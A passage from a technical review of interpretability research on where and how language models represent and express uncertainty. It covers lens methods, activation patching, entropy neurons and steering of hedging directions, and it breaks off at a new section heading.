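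Their own method groups activations by what the model is doing over a stretch of text. One group, which they label disambiguation, includes both "Wait, we already added 6" and "we can try to factor the polynomial maybe". Steering towards a cluster in that group increased the markers on 30 of the 33 prompts, from an average of 0.8 to 3.1 per 1,000 characters. Hedging and re-checking appear together at this coarser level too. If they share a state inside the model, it may be hard to remove the hedges without also removing useful checks.

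### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens gives researchers a direction for "perhaps" at every layer without requiring them to collect hedged answers. It turns an activation into a ranked list of words that the activation makes the model more likely to say. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic introduced it in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published by Anthropic in July 2026, and ran most of their experiments on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

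An older tool, the logit lens, takes an activation from a middle layer and applies the model's final step to it, as though the remaining layers did not exist. This works well near the end of the model but badly earlier on, because earlier layers represent things in different coordinates. The Jacobian lens first estimates how a small change at layer ℓ moves the final layer:

J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t]

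The derivative measures how the final activation at token t′ responds to a change at token t. The average E runs over all tokens t, all positions t′ from t onwards, and 1,000 prompts. The lens then applies the final step:

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ·h_ℓ))

Here norm rescales the vector, W_U scores each word or word piece in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Because of the averaging, a word can rank highly even when the model is not about to write it. When Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the word "spider" appears in the lens at the middle layers, although it is in neither the prompt nor the answer. Replacing the "spider" component with the "ant" component changes the answer from 8 to 6.

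Gurnee and colleagues number layers by percentage of the model's depth. In roughly the first third, the lens gives mostly noise. From about layer 38 to layer 92, its top-ranked words refer to things the model is working with, and these words often stay at the top from one token to the next. In the last few layers, it mainly predicts the next token. The team examined only 25 evenly spaced layers, which they acknowledge makes the boundaries between these ranges look sharper than they are.

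This band covers more than half of the model and represents concepts as varied as spiders, countries and sums, so finding "perhaps" there would not show that hedging has its own location.

One experiment supports the lower edge without relying on the lens. The researchers blended the input vectors for two country names in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___". In the early layers, the activation moved gradually from one country to the other as they changed the blend. From about layer 38, it stayed close to one country and then switched sharply to the other. This gives no sign of an undecided state that could later become "perhaps", although the model might encode uncertainty somewhere other than between the two countries.

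None of the paper's main experiments are about hedging, but the closest one tests unspoken objections. The team made Sonnet 4.5 begin its answer by choosing an option it had earlier rejected. "BUT" then appeared strongly in the lens, along with words like "despite" and "although". In 88% of cases the model still went on to argue for the option, so words that express a reservation can be readable in the middle layers even when the model writes none. When the team instead made the model start with a factual error, it nearly always corrected itself or stopped.

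Tests on open models support parts of the account but provide no evidence about doubt. Elie, in *J-space, open models*, found the same three blocks of layers in Qwen3-1.7B. An AI agent carried out most of this work, and its six experiments examine topics such as how the structure forms in training and how far ahead a change affects the text. The commentaries on the paper by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues include another replication of some of the findings on an open-weight model. *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* concludes that the lens detects something significant, but warns that it is easy to read too much into after-the-fact explanations, a caution that also applies to "BUT".

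The lens could be used to test for hedging by checking whether "perhaps", "maybe" and "might" rank higher before hedged answers than before unhedged ones. This would take little compute, because the lens needs only one matrix multiplication per layer once J_ℓ is known. It would miss some hedges, because the lens has a separate direction for each token and "I think" is normally two tokens. Finding no difference would also be weak evidence, because the lens itself can be noisy. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that some positions contribute very noisy derivatives that corrupt the average. Their revised lens mostly discards the affected groups of activations, and it found intermediate concepts more reliably in preliminary tests.

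### Why readable does not mean located

Like the object-counting vision models discussed earlier, language models don't always use the information that can be read from their activations. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and other languages and set several tasks on each. The name of the language appeared in the lens about equally often in every task. They then replaced the component for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model now answered French when asked which language the passage was in, and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But when it had to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The experiment used only eight passages, but the pattern held on nearly every trial. By analogy, a readable "unsure" signal might determine how confident a model says it is when asked, but have no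 effect on whether it writes "perhaps" unprompted.

The usual control, an equally large edit elsewhere, is especially important for the difference of averages because most of that vector may be irrelevant to the behaviour. Gurnee and colleagues built concept vectors by subtracting averages, then split each one into a part that the lens could express and a remainder. The first part accounted for only 6–7% of the vector's variance. When they scaled both parts to the same size and swapped one concept for another, the first part put the new concept among the model's top five outputs in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder. A hedging direction could likewise separate the two sets of answers very well mainly through components that have no influence on hedging.

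A lens can also miss information that the model is using. When Sonnet 4.5 continued a text with fixed-width lines, it broke the lines in about the right place, so it must have kept track of their length. But no numbers appeared in the lens until the team asked a question that required the count. A layer may therefore carry information that affects hedging even if the lens shows no sign of doubt there.

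Since the residual stream carries each layer's output forward, a probe's success at layer 30 does not show which layer wrote the signal. The score there along a direction r, however, splits exactly into a part from the token's starting vector h_0 and a part from each layer:

r·h_30 = r·h_0 + r·Δ_1 + r·Δ_2 + … + r·Δ_30

Here Δ_1 is what layer 1 added, and so on. If the score at layer 30 is 6 and layer 12 contributed 5 of it, plotting each layer's contribution instead of the running total would single out layer 12. This method works less well if the direction changes between layers, as Jiang and colleagues found for a related direction in Qwen3-8B. A more direct control is to remove the signal at layer 12 and see whether the later layers still separate the answers.

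Late layers can also carry information that the model no longer uses. In *Depth-Wise Emergence of Prediction-Centric Geometry in Large Language Models*, Haim and McNamee (2026) gave three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters prompts such as "Two months from May is". At each layer, they took the difference between the average activations for two starting months and added it at the month token. This shifted the model's answer mainly in the first two-thirds of the layers. In the last third, it worked better to average activations at the final token by the month the model was about to predict, and add the difference there. Hedging may therefore appear to be in different layers depending on whether the direction comes from hedges in the prompt, as in the work of Sridhar and colleagues, or from the model's own hedged answers.

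The remaining possibility is that the probe is only detecting hedge words already in the text. Ustaomeroglu and Qu provide some evidence that this can happen. They gave Pythia-160M, a small open model, stories that moved between unrelated scenes, such as a football match, a rainstorm and a library. In both the raw activations and the sparse features, occurrences of "and" from different scenes clustered with each other instead of with other words from the same scene. A probe on the activations at the answer's tokens could likewise detect "perhaps" whether or not the model is uncertain.

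A baseline that uses only the words, such as a count from van Nuenen and Sachdeva's list, would show how much of the probe's accuracy the wording explains. Another control keeps the text fixed and varies the question before it. Gurnee and colleagues did this with a passage whose next word had to be an adjective. When the question asked for the next word's part of speech, "adjective" appeared in the lens while the model read the passage, but not when the question asked for the word itself. The passage was the same both times, so its wording couldn't explain the difference. A version for hedging could show the model the same draft answer after a question that calls for caution and after one that doesn't.

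Ji and colleagues avoided this problem for their verbal-uncertainty direction by reading activations at the end of the question, before the model had written any hedges. But a probe trained there may learn to detect the question's topic rather than hedging. If most of the hedged answers are about obscure sports results, a probe that only detects sport would score well, so the test questions should come from topics absent from the training set.

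Even a probe that passes all of these tests can't predict every hedge. Given the same question, a model may answer "Canberra" on one run and "I think it's Canberra" on the next, even though its activations at the end of the question are the same both times, apart from tiny rounding differences. The answers differ because the software picks the next token at random from the model's probabilities. A probe at that point can only estimate how likely the model is to hedge. Researchers have to change the model's components to find out which ones set that probability.

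## Patching and ablation: where expressed confidence is produced

The most detailed work on which components set a model's expressed confidence studies ratings that the user requests, such as "Likely" or "Almost certain". These ratings are easier to study than a spontaneous "I think" because they always appear at a known place in the text, but the two may come from different mechanisms.

### One patching experiment, step by step

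In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) worked mainly with Gemma 3 27B, Google's open-weight model with 62 layers. Gemma first answered questions taken mostly from TriviaQA, a set of factual quiz questions. In a second prompt, the researchers repeated each question and Gemma's answer, and asked it to rate how likely the answer was to be correct using one of ten phrases, from "No chance" to "Almost certain".

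For example, the second prompt might contain a question about the capital of Australia, the answer "Canberra", a line break, the instructions with the ten phrases, and finally "Confidence:". The two most important tokens are the line break right after the answer and the final colon, where Gemma produces its rating. Attention only reaches back to earlier tokens, so the activations at the line break can depend on "Canberra" but not on the request for a rating.

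The experiment compares two runs of this prompt. In the clean run, Gemma processes the unchanged prompt, and the researchers save its activations. In the corrupted run, they replace the input vectors of the answer's tokens with averages over 100 other questions, which removes the answer from the input. On 200 questions for which Gemma had given high confidence ratings, this corruption lowered the ratings to the lowest class and changed the first token of the rating every time.

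They then repeated the corrupted run but put back the saved clean activation at one token and one layer, leaving everything else corrupted. If the rating rises again, that activation carries information that can drive the rating. The measure is

recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) × 100%

If the confidence is 0.95 in the clean run, 0.05 in the corrupted run and 0.27 in the patched run, the recovery is (0.27 − 0.05)/(0.95 − 0.05), or about 24%.

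Repeating the patch at each position and layer gives a map of recovery. Kumaran and colleagues tested three token positions at 22 layers. At the line break, recovery peaked at 24.3% in layer 25. At the next token, it was −1.4%, effectively zero. At the final colon, recovery rose sharply only after layer 30 and then became nearly complete.

The result at the line break is more informative than the near-complete recovery at the colon, because the last layer's activation at the colon directly determines the rating. Patching a single activation at the line break, computed before the prompt mentions confidence, restored about a quarter of the lost confidence while the rest of the prompt's activations stayed corrupted.

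### Stored beside the answer, retrieved later

Kumaran and colleagues tested two hypotheses about when Gemma computes its confidence. The first is that Gemma computes it only when prompted for it, by attending from the final colon back to the question and answer. The second is that Gemma computes it automatically as it finishes the answer, stores it nearby and retrieves it later. If the second is right, changes at the line break should affect the rating, and should do so at earlier layers than changes at the colon. Four kinds of intervention produced that pattern.

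| Intervention | Effect at the line break | Effect at the final colon |
|---|---|---|
| Steering: add a high- or low-confidence direction | Ratings rise or fall, most at layers 21–25 | Ratings rise or fall, most at layers 30–35 |
| Patching: restore the clean activation | 24.3% recovery at layer 25 | Nearly full recovery after layer 30 |
| Ablation: substitute an average activation | Partial disruption, most at layer 25 | Partial disruption after layer 30 |
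| Swap: insert another question's activation | Ratings move towards the other question's, most at layer 26 | The same, at later layers |

None of the four had an appreciable effect at the token after the line break.

The swap experiment tests whether the activation at the line break carries confidence or only the content of the answer. The researchers took this activation from one question and inserted it into another, matching the two questions for length. Activations from low-confidence questions lowered the ratings of high-confidence questions, and the reverse swap raised the ratings of low-confidence ones. Both effects were larger than those of swaps between questions with similar ratings. If the activation carried only content, the disruption should have been about the same whether the donor question had a high or a low rating.

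To trace the route from the answer to the rating, the team blocked attention between chosen tokens. With the ten-phrase prompt, blocking attention from the colon to the line break had no effect, probably because some of the hundred or more tokens in between already carried the information. So the team switched to a short prompt that asks for a digit from 0 to 9, and the same block around layers 30–36 changed about 21% of the ratings, compared with about 10% for a control block. Blocking attention from the colon to the question and answer had no more effect than the control. Blocking attention from the line break to the answer at layers 22–28 changed about 20% of ratings. Information therefore seems to pass from the answer to the line break and then to the colon.

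Other routes also carry some of the confidence information. In the ten-phrase prompt, blocking every later token from attending to the last token of the answer changed 50% of the ratings. When only the line break could attend to that token, 20% changed, still about twice the control figure. Kumaran and colleagues describe storage and retrieval as the dominant pathway in these settings, but not the only one.

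The main pattern also appeared in Qwen 2.5 7B, and in Gemma on mathematics problems and multiple-choice questions, although the swap effect on the multiple-choice set was not statistically significant. The most interesting exception was Magistral Small, Mistral's 24-billion-parameter reasoning model. Patching and swapping at the line break also worked there, but ablating the line break had no effect. Probes could read the model's confidence increasingly well along its reasoning trace, and best at its last token, so the model could presumably retrieve it from there at the colon. An ablation that has no effect in a reasoning model may therefore mean only that the model keeps the same information elsewhere.

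### What the stored signal contains

Kumaran and colleagues tested whether the stored signal only records how probable the answer's tokens were. Six summaries of those probabilities, including the average and minimum log-probability, explained 10% of the variance in Gemma's ratings, and activations at the line break explained a further 38%. The researchers conclude that Gemma evaluates how well the answer fits the question. They may be right, but even with this extra information, the ratings were slightly worse than the average log-probability at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.71 compared with 0.75.

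The 38% figure comes from layer 40, where the activations added most to the prediction, but patching the line break worked best at layer 25. Probes also decoded confidence well at the next token, where no intervention had any effect. Here too, using probes alone would have identified the wrong layer, and possibly the wrong token.

Kumaran and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini check that Gemma's answers contained no hedging language, so the directions they found don't detect words like "maybe" or "perhaps". The confidence signal forms after the answer, so it can't have produced a hedge that comes before the answer, as in "I think it's Canberra". The last token before the answer is a better candidate for that kind of hedge, and interventions there had no effect on the later rating. A probe there explained only about 20% of the variance in ratings, against about 75% at the line break. The stored signal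 could in principle produce a hedge that follows the answer, as in "Canberra, though I'm not certain", but the study didn't test this.

The experiments also can't show whether correctness depends on the signal, because the answer was already in the prompt before any intervention. They show that expressed confidence can change while the answer stays the same. The steering direction came from 50 correct answers, the 25 with the highest confidence ratings and the 25 with the lowest, so it distinguishes high from low confidence among correct answers and doesn't identify which answers are correct.

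### Whether confidence and recall share components

Teplica, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SCIURus*, asked whether a model's accuracy and its uncertainty come from the same components. They used eight Llama and Gemma models with 2 to 13 billion parameters and measured uncertainty with a probe for "the probability that I know", or P(IK). They sampled 32 answers to each question and trained the probe to predict the fraction that were right from the last layer's activations at the end of the question. If 15 were right, the target was 0.47.

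Their patching experiment used questions such as "What is the religion of Abdullah Ahmad Badawi?" They replaced the input vectors for the name with zeros, then restored clean activations at one token and layer at a time. Each restoration gave two numbers: m, the probability of the correct first token of the answer, and p, the probe's output. If recall and uncertainty share components, a restoration should bring both back by the same proportion:

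(m_restored − m_corrupted) / (m_clean − m_corrupted) = (p_restored − p_corrupted) / (p_clean − p_corrupted)

Suppose p is 0.9 in the clean run and 0.3 in the corrupted run, and a restoration brings it halfway back, to 0.6. If m is 0.8 in the clean run and 0.2 in the corrupted run, the formula predicts that m also moves halfway back, to 0.5. On a sample of 100 questions, leaving out those where the model assigned almost no probability to the right answer, these predictions explained more than 60% of the variance in m in most cases. The most important places formed two clusters, at the name in earlier layers and at the final token in later layers.

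Teplica and colleagues also removed whole attention or MLP layers by setting their output to zero. The size of the change in the probe predicted the loss of accuracy better than chance in 36 of 38 combinations of model and dataset, but the median R² was only 0.33, so it typically left about two-thirds of the variation unexplained. They then repeatedly removed a random 20% of the components and estimated each component's effect by regression. The effects on accuracy and on the probe were correlated in all but one case.

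They conclude that the same components serve both purposes "largely, albeit not entirely". One exception was the question of who owns Google Street View. Restoring the token "Google" raised the probe's output but lowered the probability of the correct answer, also "Google", below its level in the corrupted run. In other cases, answer information and uncertainty information reached the final token through attention heads in different layers.

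The probe was trained to predict correctness, so its output should change when an edit destroys the model's recall. Removing an early or late MLP layer can also stop a model from writing coherent text, which lowers accuracy for reasons unrelated to the question. And the model may never use the information the probe reads. The results are good evidence that the information needed to judge whether the model knows an answer arises where the model recalls it, but they don't show that those components cause the model to say "I'm not sure".

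This can be consistent with Kumaran and colleagues' failure to change the rating by intervening at the token that produces the answer, because a location in the activations is different from a location in the weights. A layer applies the same weights at every token, so those weights could help recall "Canberra" at one token and evaluate it at the next. Editing activations at the line break can leave the answer unchanged, whereas editing the weights affects every token and could change the answer too.

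### Entropy neurons

Before these studies, the best-known candidates for a confidence mechanism were a few neurons in the last layer. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) explains how these "entropy neurons" make a model's next-token probabilities more or less spread out.

The mechanism depends on normalisation, in which the model divides the residual stream's vector by a measure of its overall size before scoring each possible next token. Entropy neurons write to directions that have almost no influence on the scores. GPT-2 Small has roughly a dozen such directions out of 768. Writing there makes the vector longer without favouring any token, so the division shrinks all the scores together.

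Suppose the scores for Canberra, Sydney and Melbourne are 2, 1 and 0. Softmax turns these into probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%. If an entropy neuron halves the scores to 1, 0.5 and 0, Canberra still ranks first, but its probability falls to 51%, while Sydney's rises to 31% and Melbourne's to 19%.

The researchers tested this by fixing each neuron at its average value and measuring the change in the model's prediction loss, which is higher when the model gives less probability to the actual next token. They then repeated the ablation while also holding the divisor fixed. This made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons, but it removed much of the effect for six entropy neurons, so that part of the effect must have come through the division. In LLaMA2 7B, ablating entropy neurons changed the spread of the probabilities but rarely the top prediction. The paper reports similar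 neurons in GPT-2, Pythia, Phi-2 and Gemma 2B.

These neurons are the closest thing in this literature to a single control for confidence, though only for confidence in the next token. If the software always picks the most probable token, removing them will rarely change the text. If it samples, a flatter distribution makes an improbable "perhaps" more likely, but it does the same for any other improbable token, such as "Sydney". A flatter distribution reduces the loss when the top prediction is wrong and increases it when the prediction is right, which helps calibration without making the model right more often.

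The paper did not establish what computes the confidence signal that these neurons act on. Later studies examined earlier layers. Teplica and colleagues compared components throughout the model, and Kumaran and colleagues traced a route that begins around a third of the way through it. They also cite their own follow-up work, in which the token after the answer seems to help models detect their errors. They did not test whether entropy neurons adjust the stored signal at the end of its route, so the two accounts remain unconnected.

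### A point, a band or a spread-out process

The route in Gemma runs through about layers 21 to 35 out of 62, but which of these layers matter depends on the token position. Layer 33 matters at the final colon but hardly at all at the line break, because by then the relevant information has already passed from the line break to later tokens. Editing layers 21–35 at every token would therefore change much that is unrelated to the route, and editing them at only one position would miss part of it.

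Kumaran and colleagues tested every layer from 20 to 35 but only six others, so their results can't show exactly where the effect begins. Recovery at the line break was only partial, which suggests that much of the signal lies elsewhere.

In a broader survey of depth, *The Concept Allocation Zone*, the independent researcher James Henry (2026) measured where models separate texts that express a concept from texts that don't. Certainty was one of his seven original concepts. He later added ten more and studied all 17 in 28 models, which he describes in *Causally Active, Not Decorative* (Henry, 2026), self-published on his website.

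At each layer ℓ, Henry calculates

S(ℓ) = ‖mean(A) − mean(B)‖ / √(½(tr Σ_A + tr Σ_B))

where A and B are the two sets of activations and the denominator measures how widely each set is spread around its own average. Dividing by the spread largely avoids the vector-length problem in the work of Sridhar and colleagues. A zone is then a stretch of layers around a peak in S, bounded by the low points on either side.

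In the later study, Henry found more than one zone for 76.3% of concept-model pairs. That supports the view that concepts develop over many layers, but the method assigns every layer to a zone, so zones can't show that a concept is confined to part of the model. In GPT-2-XL, for example, the method found only one zone for certainty, so that zone covers all 48 layers. Certainty peaks at layer 23, but so does moral valence, and temporal order, sentiment and causation all peak within two layers of it.

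Henry also removed each concept's direction at its peak. This reduced the separation between the two sets of texts 3.59 times as much as removing it just outside the peak, and over 600 times as much as removing a random direction. In 304 of 442 cases, removing the direction just after the zone's end reduced the separation even more. These ratios are not decisive, because Henry measured separation along the same direction he removed, so some reduction is guaranteed. He acknowledges this, and reports that none of his seven advance predictions was confirmed. In the one test on next-token predictions, there was no difference between peaks and matched control layers.

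His certainty texts are also inputs to the model, so they don't necessarily involve the model's own doubt. The study gives some support for a gradual process, but none for a distinct band for certainty, let alone for hedging.

### How patching maps can mislead

Patching can produce the expected behaviour through a pathway the model doesn't normally use. This risk is greatest when researchers patch one direction within an activation instead of the whole vector.

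Suppose three numbers inside a model describe its confidence, where 1 means sure and −1 means unsure. The model's confidence rating is the first number plus twice the third. The second number always equals the first, but the model doesn't use it. The third is always 0, so it would affect the rating only if it were changed. A question the model is sure about gives (1, 1, 0), so its rating is 1 + 2×0 = 1.

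Patching the direction (0, 1, 1) from an unsure question, (−1, −1, 0), into the sure one gives (1, 0, −1), with a rating of 1 − 2 = −1. The patch has made the model unsure, as it would if the direction carried the model's confidence. But the first number, which normally determines the rating, hasn't changed. The rating changed because the two questions differ in the second number, which has no effect on the rating, and patching along this direction turned that difference into a change in the third number, which is normally inactive. Patching all three numbers would have changed the rating through the first number.

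The patches and swaps by Kumaran and colleagues replace the whole vector at a token, which makes this problem less likely, but their steering adds a single direction. To check that edited activations stayed realistic, they compared the vectors' angles and lengths with the natural variation between questions. They report that all the edits stayed within the natural range, but in their figures, the stronger steering setting lowered the cosine similarity to the unedited activation at the line break to between 0.992 and 0.994, below the natural range of 0.998 to 1. Steering shifted activations at the next token by a similar amount without affecting the ratings, which is better evidence against general damage than the range check.

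A map can also look sharper than the underlying effect if researchers use the same questions to choose the best layers and to measure their effect. If all 22 tested layers had a true recovery of 20%, with independent measurement errors of 3 points each, the best layer would show about 26% on average and look like a peak.

Tai (2026), in *Auditing CoT Answer-Hijack Patches*, tested this problem on maths questions. He added misleading material to the prompts, such as a riddle or worked examples with wrong answers, to make Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3-8B fail questions they could otherwise solve. He then patched in an activation from the unmodified prompt while the model produced its first new token. To check the resulting bands of layers, he used half of the questions to choose the layers where patching restored at least 30% of the answers, then measured those layers on the other half.

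In three of the six combinations of model and misleading material, the bands were reliable, and layers inside the band restored 18 to 45 percentage points more answers than layers outside it. The single best layer was much less reliable. It was the same in both halves of 49% of random splits for one combination, 33% for another and none for the third. The evidence can therefore support a claim about a range of layers without supporting one about a single layer, such as layer 16.

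Tai also replaced the clean activation with random numbers of a similar spread. For Qwen with the riddle, the clean activation restored 40% of answers, the random one 42%, and a vector of zeros 20%. The patch could work without carrying any information about the right answer, presumably because disturbing the misleading computation was enough. With the wrong worked examples in Llama3-8B, the clean activation did better than random numbers, restoring 70% of answers compared with 52%. So restoring correct answers by patching a layer doesn't establish that the layer contains the reasoning needed to reach them.

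Kumaran and colleagues did not report patches with random vectors, but their swaps provide a similar check. Random disturbance could lower or scatter ratings, but it would not reliably raise them when the donor question had a high rating and lower them when it had a low one. Their 24.3% figure comes from the layer with the highest recovery, so it is probably somewhat too high. The order of the two positions is better supported, because the line break came before the colon in steering, patching, ablation and swaps.

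## Steering a verbal-uncertainty direction in factual answers

The patching experiments traced a signal behind ratings that the user requests, so hedges in ordinary answers need a separate test. Ji and colleagues ran the most direct one so far, in four open-weight models. They found a direction for hedging, pushed each model along it while it answered factual questions, and measured how its right and wrong answers changed.

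### Extracting the direction

The researchers used short factual questions from three datasets, TriviaQA, NQ-Open and PopQA, and told each model to answer in one sentence and to hedge if it was uncertain. Llama-3.1-70B then scored the verbal uncertainty of several answers to each question from 0 to 1. To compute the difference of averages described earlier, the researchers put questions with an average score of 0.05 or less in the certain set and those with 0.9 or more in the uncertain set.

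An ordinary hedge scores well below 0.9 for uncertainty. In the examples given to the judge model, an answer with "I think" scores 0.2, and one that starts "I'm not really sure about this" scores 0.4. Only an answer that avoids the question scores 1. To average 0.9, a model must have declined to answer nearly every time, so the direction probably has more to do with declining than with mild hedging.

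Since a language model chose the examples and scored the results, the direction might have captured a quirk of the judge. To check this, Ji and colleagues extracted a second direction without the judge, by measuring how closely each answer resembled a list of stock phrases. Adding that direction to Llama-3.1-8B also raised verbal uncertainty. However, the list includes "No idea, sorry" and "I simply don't know", so it also mixes hedging with declining to answer.

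They then steered every token at layers 15–31 of Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B and at layers 16–27 of Qwen2.5-7B. In all three models and on all three sets of questions, adding the direction increased verbal uncertainty and subtracting the direction reduced it. This is good evidence that the direction can cause hedging. The results give little information about which layers matter, because the edit in Llama covered 17 of the 32 layers at once.

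### Matching the strength to the model's uncertainty

A fixed push would add doubt to right answers as well as wrong ones. Ji and colleagues therefore set the strength separately for each question x:

α(x) = clip(SU(x) − VU(x), 0, α_max)

SU is semantic entropy divided by its largest possible value, VU is verbal uncertainty, and clip keeps the result between 0 and α_max. With ten sampled answers, the largest possible entropy is ln 10, or 2.30. If the answers form five pairs, each with a different meaning, the entropy is ln 5, or 1.61, and SU is 0.70. If VU is 0.1, the strength is 0.6 before the cap is applied. If VU is also 0.70, the strength is 0. The cap is 0.4 for Mistral, 3 for Qwen and 4 for Llama-3.1-70B. The gap between SU and VU can't exceed 1, so the researchers presumably rescaled it for the last two models. They steered only the answers a detector had flagged as likely errors.

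One example shows how steering strength changes an answer. The question is which river bounds Manhattan besides the Hudson and the East, and the unsteered model correctly names the Harlem River. At strengths of 0.14 and 0.70, the model expresses uncertainty but still names the Harlem. At 1.4, it no longer gives the answer and responds that it can't verify the name.

The rule relies on semantic entropy, which can be high for correct answers and low for wrong ones. When asked which horse won the 2013 Grand National, Llama correctly named Auroras Encore in its sampled answers, but the answers gave different jockeys and winning times. The entropy was 1.83, and after steering the model declined to answer. When asked for a third divided by a half, it repeatedly treated "a third" as 3 and got 6. The entropy was zero, so the rule would not change this answer.

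### Fewer confident errors or more right answers

In this work, a hallucination is a wrong answer that the model gives instead of declining to answer. The rate of confident hallucinations can fall because the model gives more right answers, or because it hedges or withholds its wrong ones. Two edits could therefore each halve a model's confident errors even if only one of them led to more right answers.

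| | Before | Edit that adds hedges and refusals | Edit that corrects answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 50 | 50 | 70 |
| Wrong and confident | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| Wrong but hedged | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| Declined | 10 | 18 | 10 |

Counting only confident errors would give both edits the same score, even though only the second produces new right answers (20 of them). Measuring accuracy only on the questions the model attempts doesn't fully solve this problem. Under the first edit, that accuracy rises from 50 out of 90 (56%) to 50 out of 82 (61%) because the model attempts fewer questions that it would get wrong. The first edit is still useful to readers, who now get a warning on some of the errors.

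Ji and colleagues' results look like the first edit, with a small loss of right answers. The table shows percentages of all questions before and after steering, averaged over the three question sets. Hedged errors are all errors minus the confident ones. Before steering, hedged errors were rare enough that the researchers counted every error as confident.

| Model | Right | Wrong and confident | Wrong but hedged | Declined |
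|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.5 → 46.4 | 32.4 → 22.3 | 0 → 3.4 | 19.1 → 27.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 45.3 → 43.4 | 46.9 → 29.1 | 0 → 6.3 | 7.8 → 21.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.7 → 34.9 | 48.1 → 34.6 | 0 → 8.5 | 16.2 → 22.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 64.1 → 62.9 | 29.7 → 23.5 | 0 → 3.5 | 6.1 → 10.1 |

Confident errors fell by about 30% on average in relative terms. The share of correct answers also fell in all 12 combinations of model and question set, by 0.2 to 3.0 percentage points. Several of these drops are too small to mean much individually, but chance alone would be unlikely to produce a drop in all 12.

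For Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral, about two-thirds of the drop in confident errors came from a drop in total errors, and refusals rose by slightly more than total errors fell. In the other two models, more than half of the drop came from wrong answers that were now hedged. These are net figures, so they don't show what happened to each question, but they do show that the edit mostly changed whether the models answered and whether they hedged. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that adjusting how a model expresses uncertainty doesn't necessarily correct its hallucinations.

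*Do I Really Know?* (2026), which trains models to check their own answers, counts unnecessary abstentions separately from appropriate ones. One method it tests removes many wrong answers but also causes many unnecessary abstentions, often on questions the original model answered correctly. The same kind of count for Llama-3.1-8B would show how much of the 8.8-point rise in refusals was unnecessary. At least 2.1 points probably were, because correct answers fell by that much.

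### Extensions from 2026

In *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026) used a small set of features instead of a single direction, and tested removing them as well as adding them. Their questions are short logic puzzles. For example, a pencil is in the red, white or blue box, but not the white one, and the question is whether it is in the blue one. The right answer is that it might be. If the puzzle also rules out the red box, the right answer is yes.

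Mazzaccara and colleagues decomposed the MLP blocks of Qwen3-4B with transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but predict a block's output from its input. From layers 20–29 they picked the 20 features that were both more active in the uncertain stories and most responsible for "might" or "could". When they set those features to zero on 206 stories that the model had correctly hedged, it dropped the hedge in all of them, usually writing "is" or "did" instead. Removing 20 random features had no effect, nor did suppressing the 20 leading features for certainty. They conclude that certainty is the model's default and that a small group of features overrides it.

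The model's ordinary hedges in these stories therefore depend on the 20 features, which a successful push alone couldn't show. The boundaries of the layer range are less certain, because the researchers chose layers 20–29 before they looked for features, and their diagrams show influential features as late as layer 35.

Making the 20 features 2.5 times as active also corrected the model's answers on 32 of the 34 stories in which it had wrongly written "is". But the hedge is the right answer to these uncertain stories, so any edit that adds "might" counts as a correction. The team also amplified the features only on stories that the model had got wrong. The same edit might have spoiled answers that should have been "is" if the team had used it on every story.

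Amplifying the features affected refusals and answers in other languages but had almost no effect on numerical confidence ratings. It turned 30 of 82 overconfident answers into "I don't know" when the prompt offered that option, and corrected some errors in Italian and Chinese. When the model had to rate its confidence from 1 to 5, the same edit changed only one of 241 overconfident ratings. The model was already putting about 95% of its probability on "5" for these ratings, so the features may be involved in ratings but too weak to change them.

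Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, steered numeric confidence in Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. They asked the models to rate their confidence on each question under 11 instructions, from very cautious to very confident, and found a direction by subtracting the activations for low ratings from those for high ratings on the same question. This comparison removes a weakness of Ji and colleagues' direction, which could partly reflect how hard or obscure the uncertain questions were. But Miao and Ungar's direction could partly represent the instruction to sound confident.

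The researchers also chose a steering strength for each question. A probe predicted how often the model would answer correctly, based on the activations at the end of the question. The researchers had already used validation questions to work out the confidence rating each strength produced, so they could choose the strength expected to match the rating to the probe's prediction. On competition-style maths problems, the calibration error fell from 35.1 to 3.3 percentage points in Mistral, from 14.9 to 3.7 in Llama and from 36.0 to 10.7 in Qwen.

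The steering didn't change the number of right answers, because the models solved the problems in separate, unsteered runs. When the model rated and solved a problem in the same run, accuracy fell as the steering moved the rating further. Miao and Ungar suggest that the two tasks interfere with each other. The probe directions for accuracy and stated confidence were almost at right angles. Directions calculated from differences of averages were less reliably independent, with a cosine similarity of up to 0.26 when the model only rated itself and as low as −0.63 when it also solved the problem.

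Other work supports the view that these directions control whether a model commits to an answer. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) steered Google's Gemma 4 along the part of the verbal-confidence direction that is independent of the answer's probability. Steering towards low confidence at layers 31–40 made the model abstain more often. Steering towards high confidence reduced abstention by a smaller amount, perhaps because the model rarely abstained to begin with.

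Steering can also add unjustified doubt. In *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity* (2026), a model was asked when the current Dalai Lama was born. Without steering, its output identified no ambiguity in the question. With an ambiguity vector added, the output described the wording as slightly ambiguous because several people have held the title, even though "current" specifies which one. *U-Space* (2026) has directions for four kinds of uncertainty, including ambiguity, and uses the ambiguity direction to lower a model's confidence partway through its reasoning.

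### Which layers steer well

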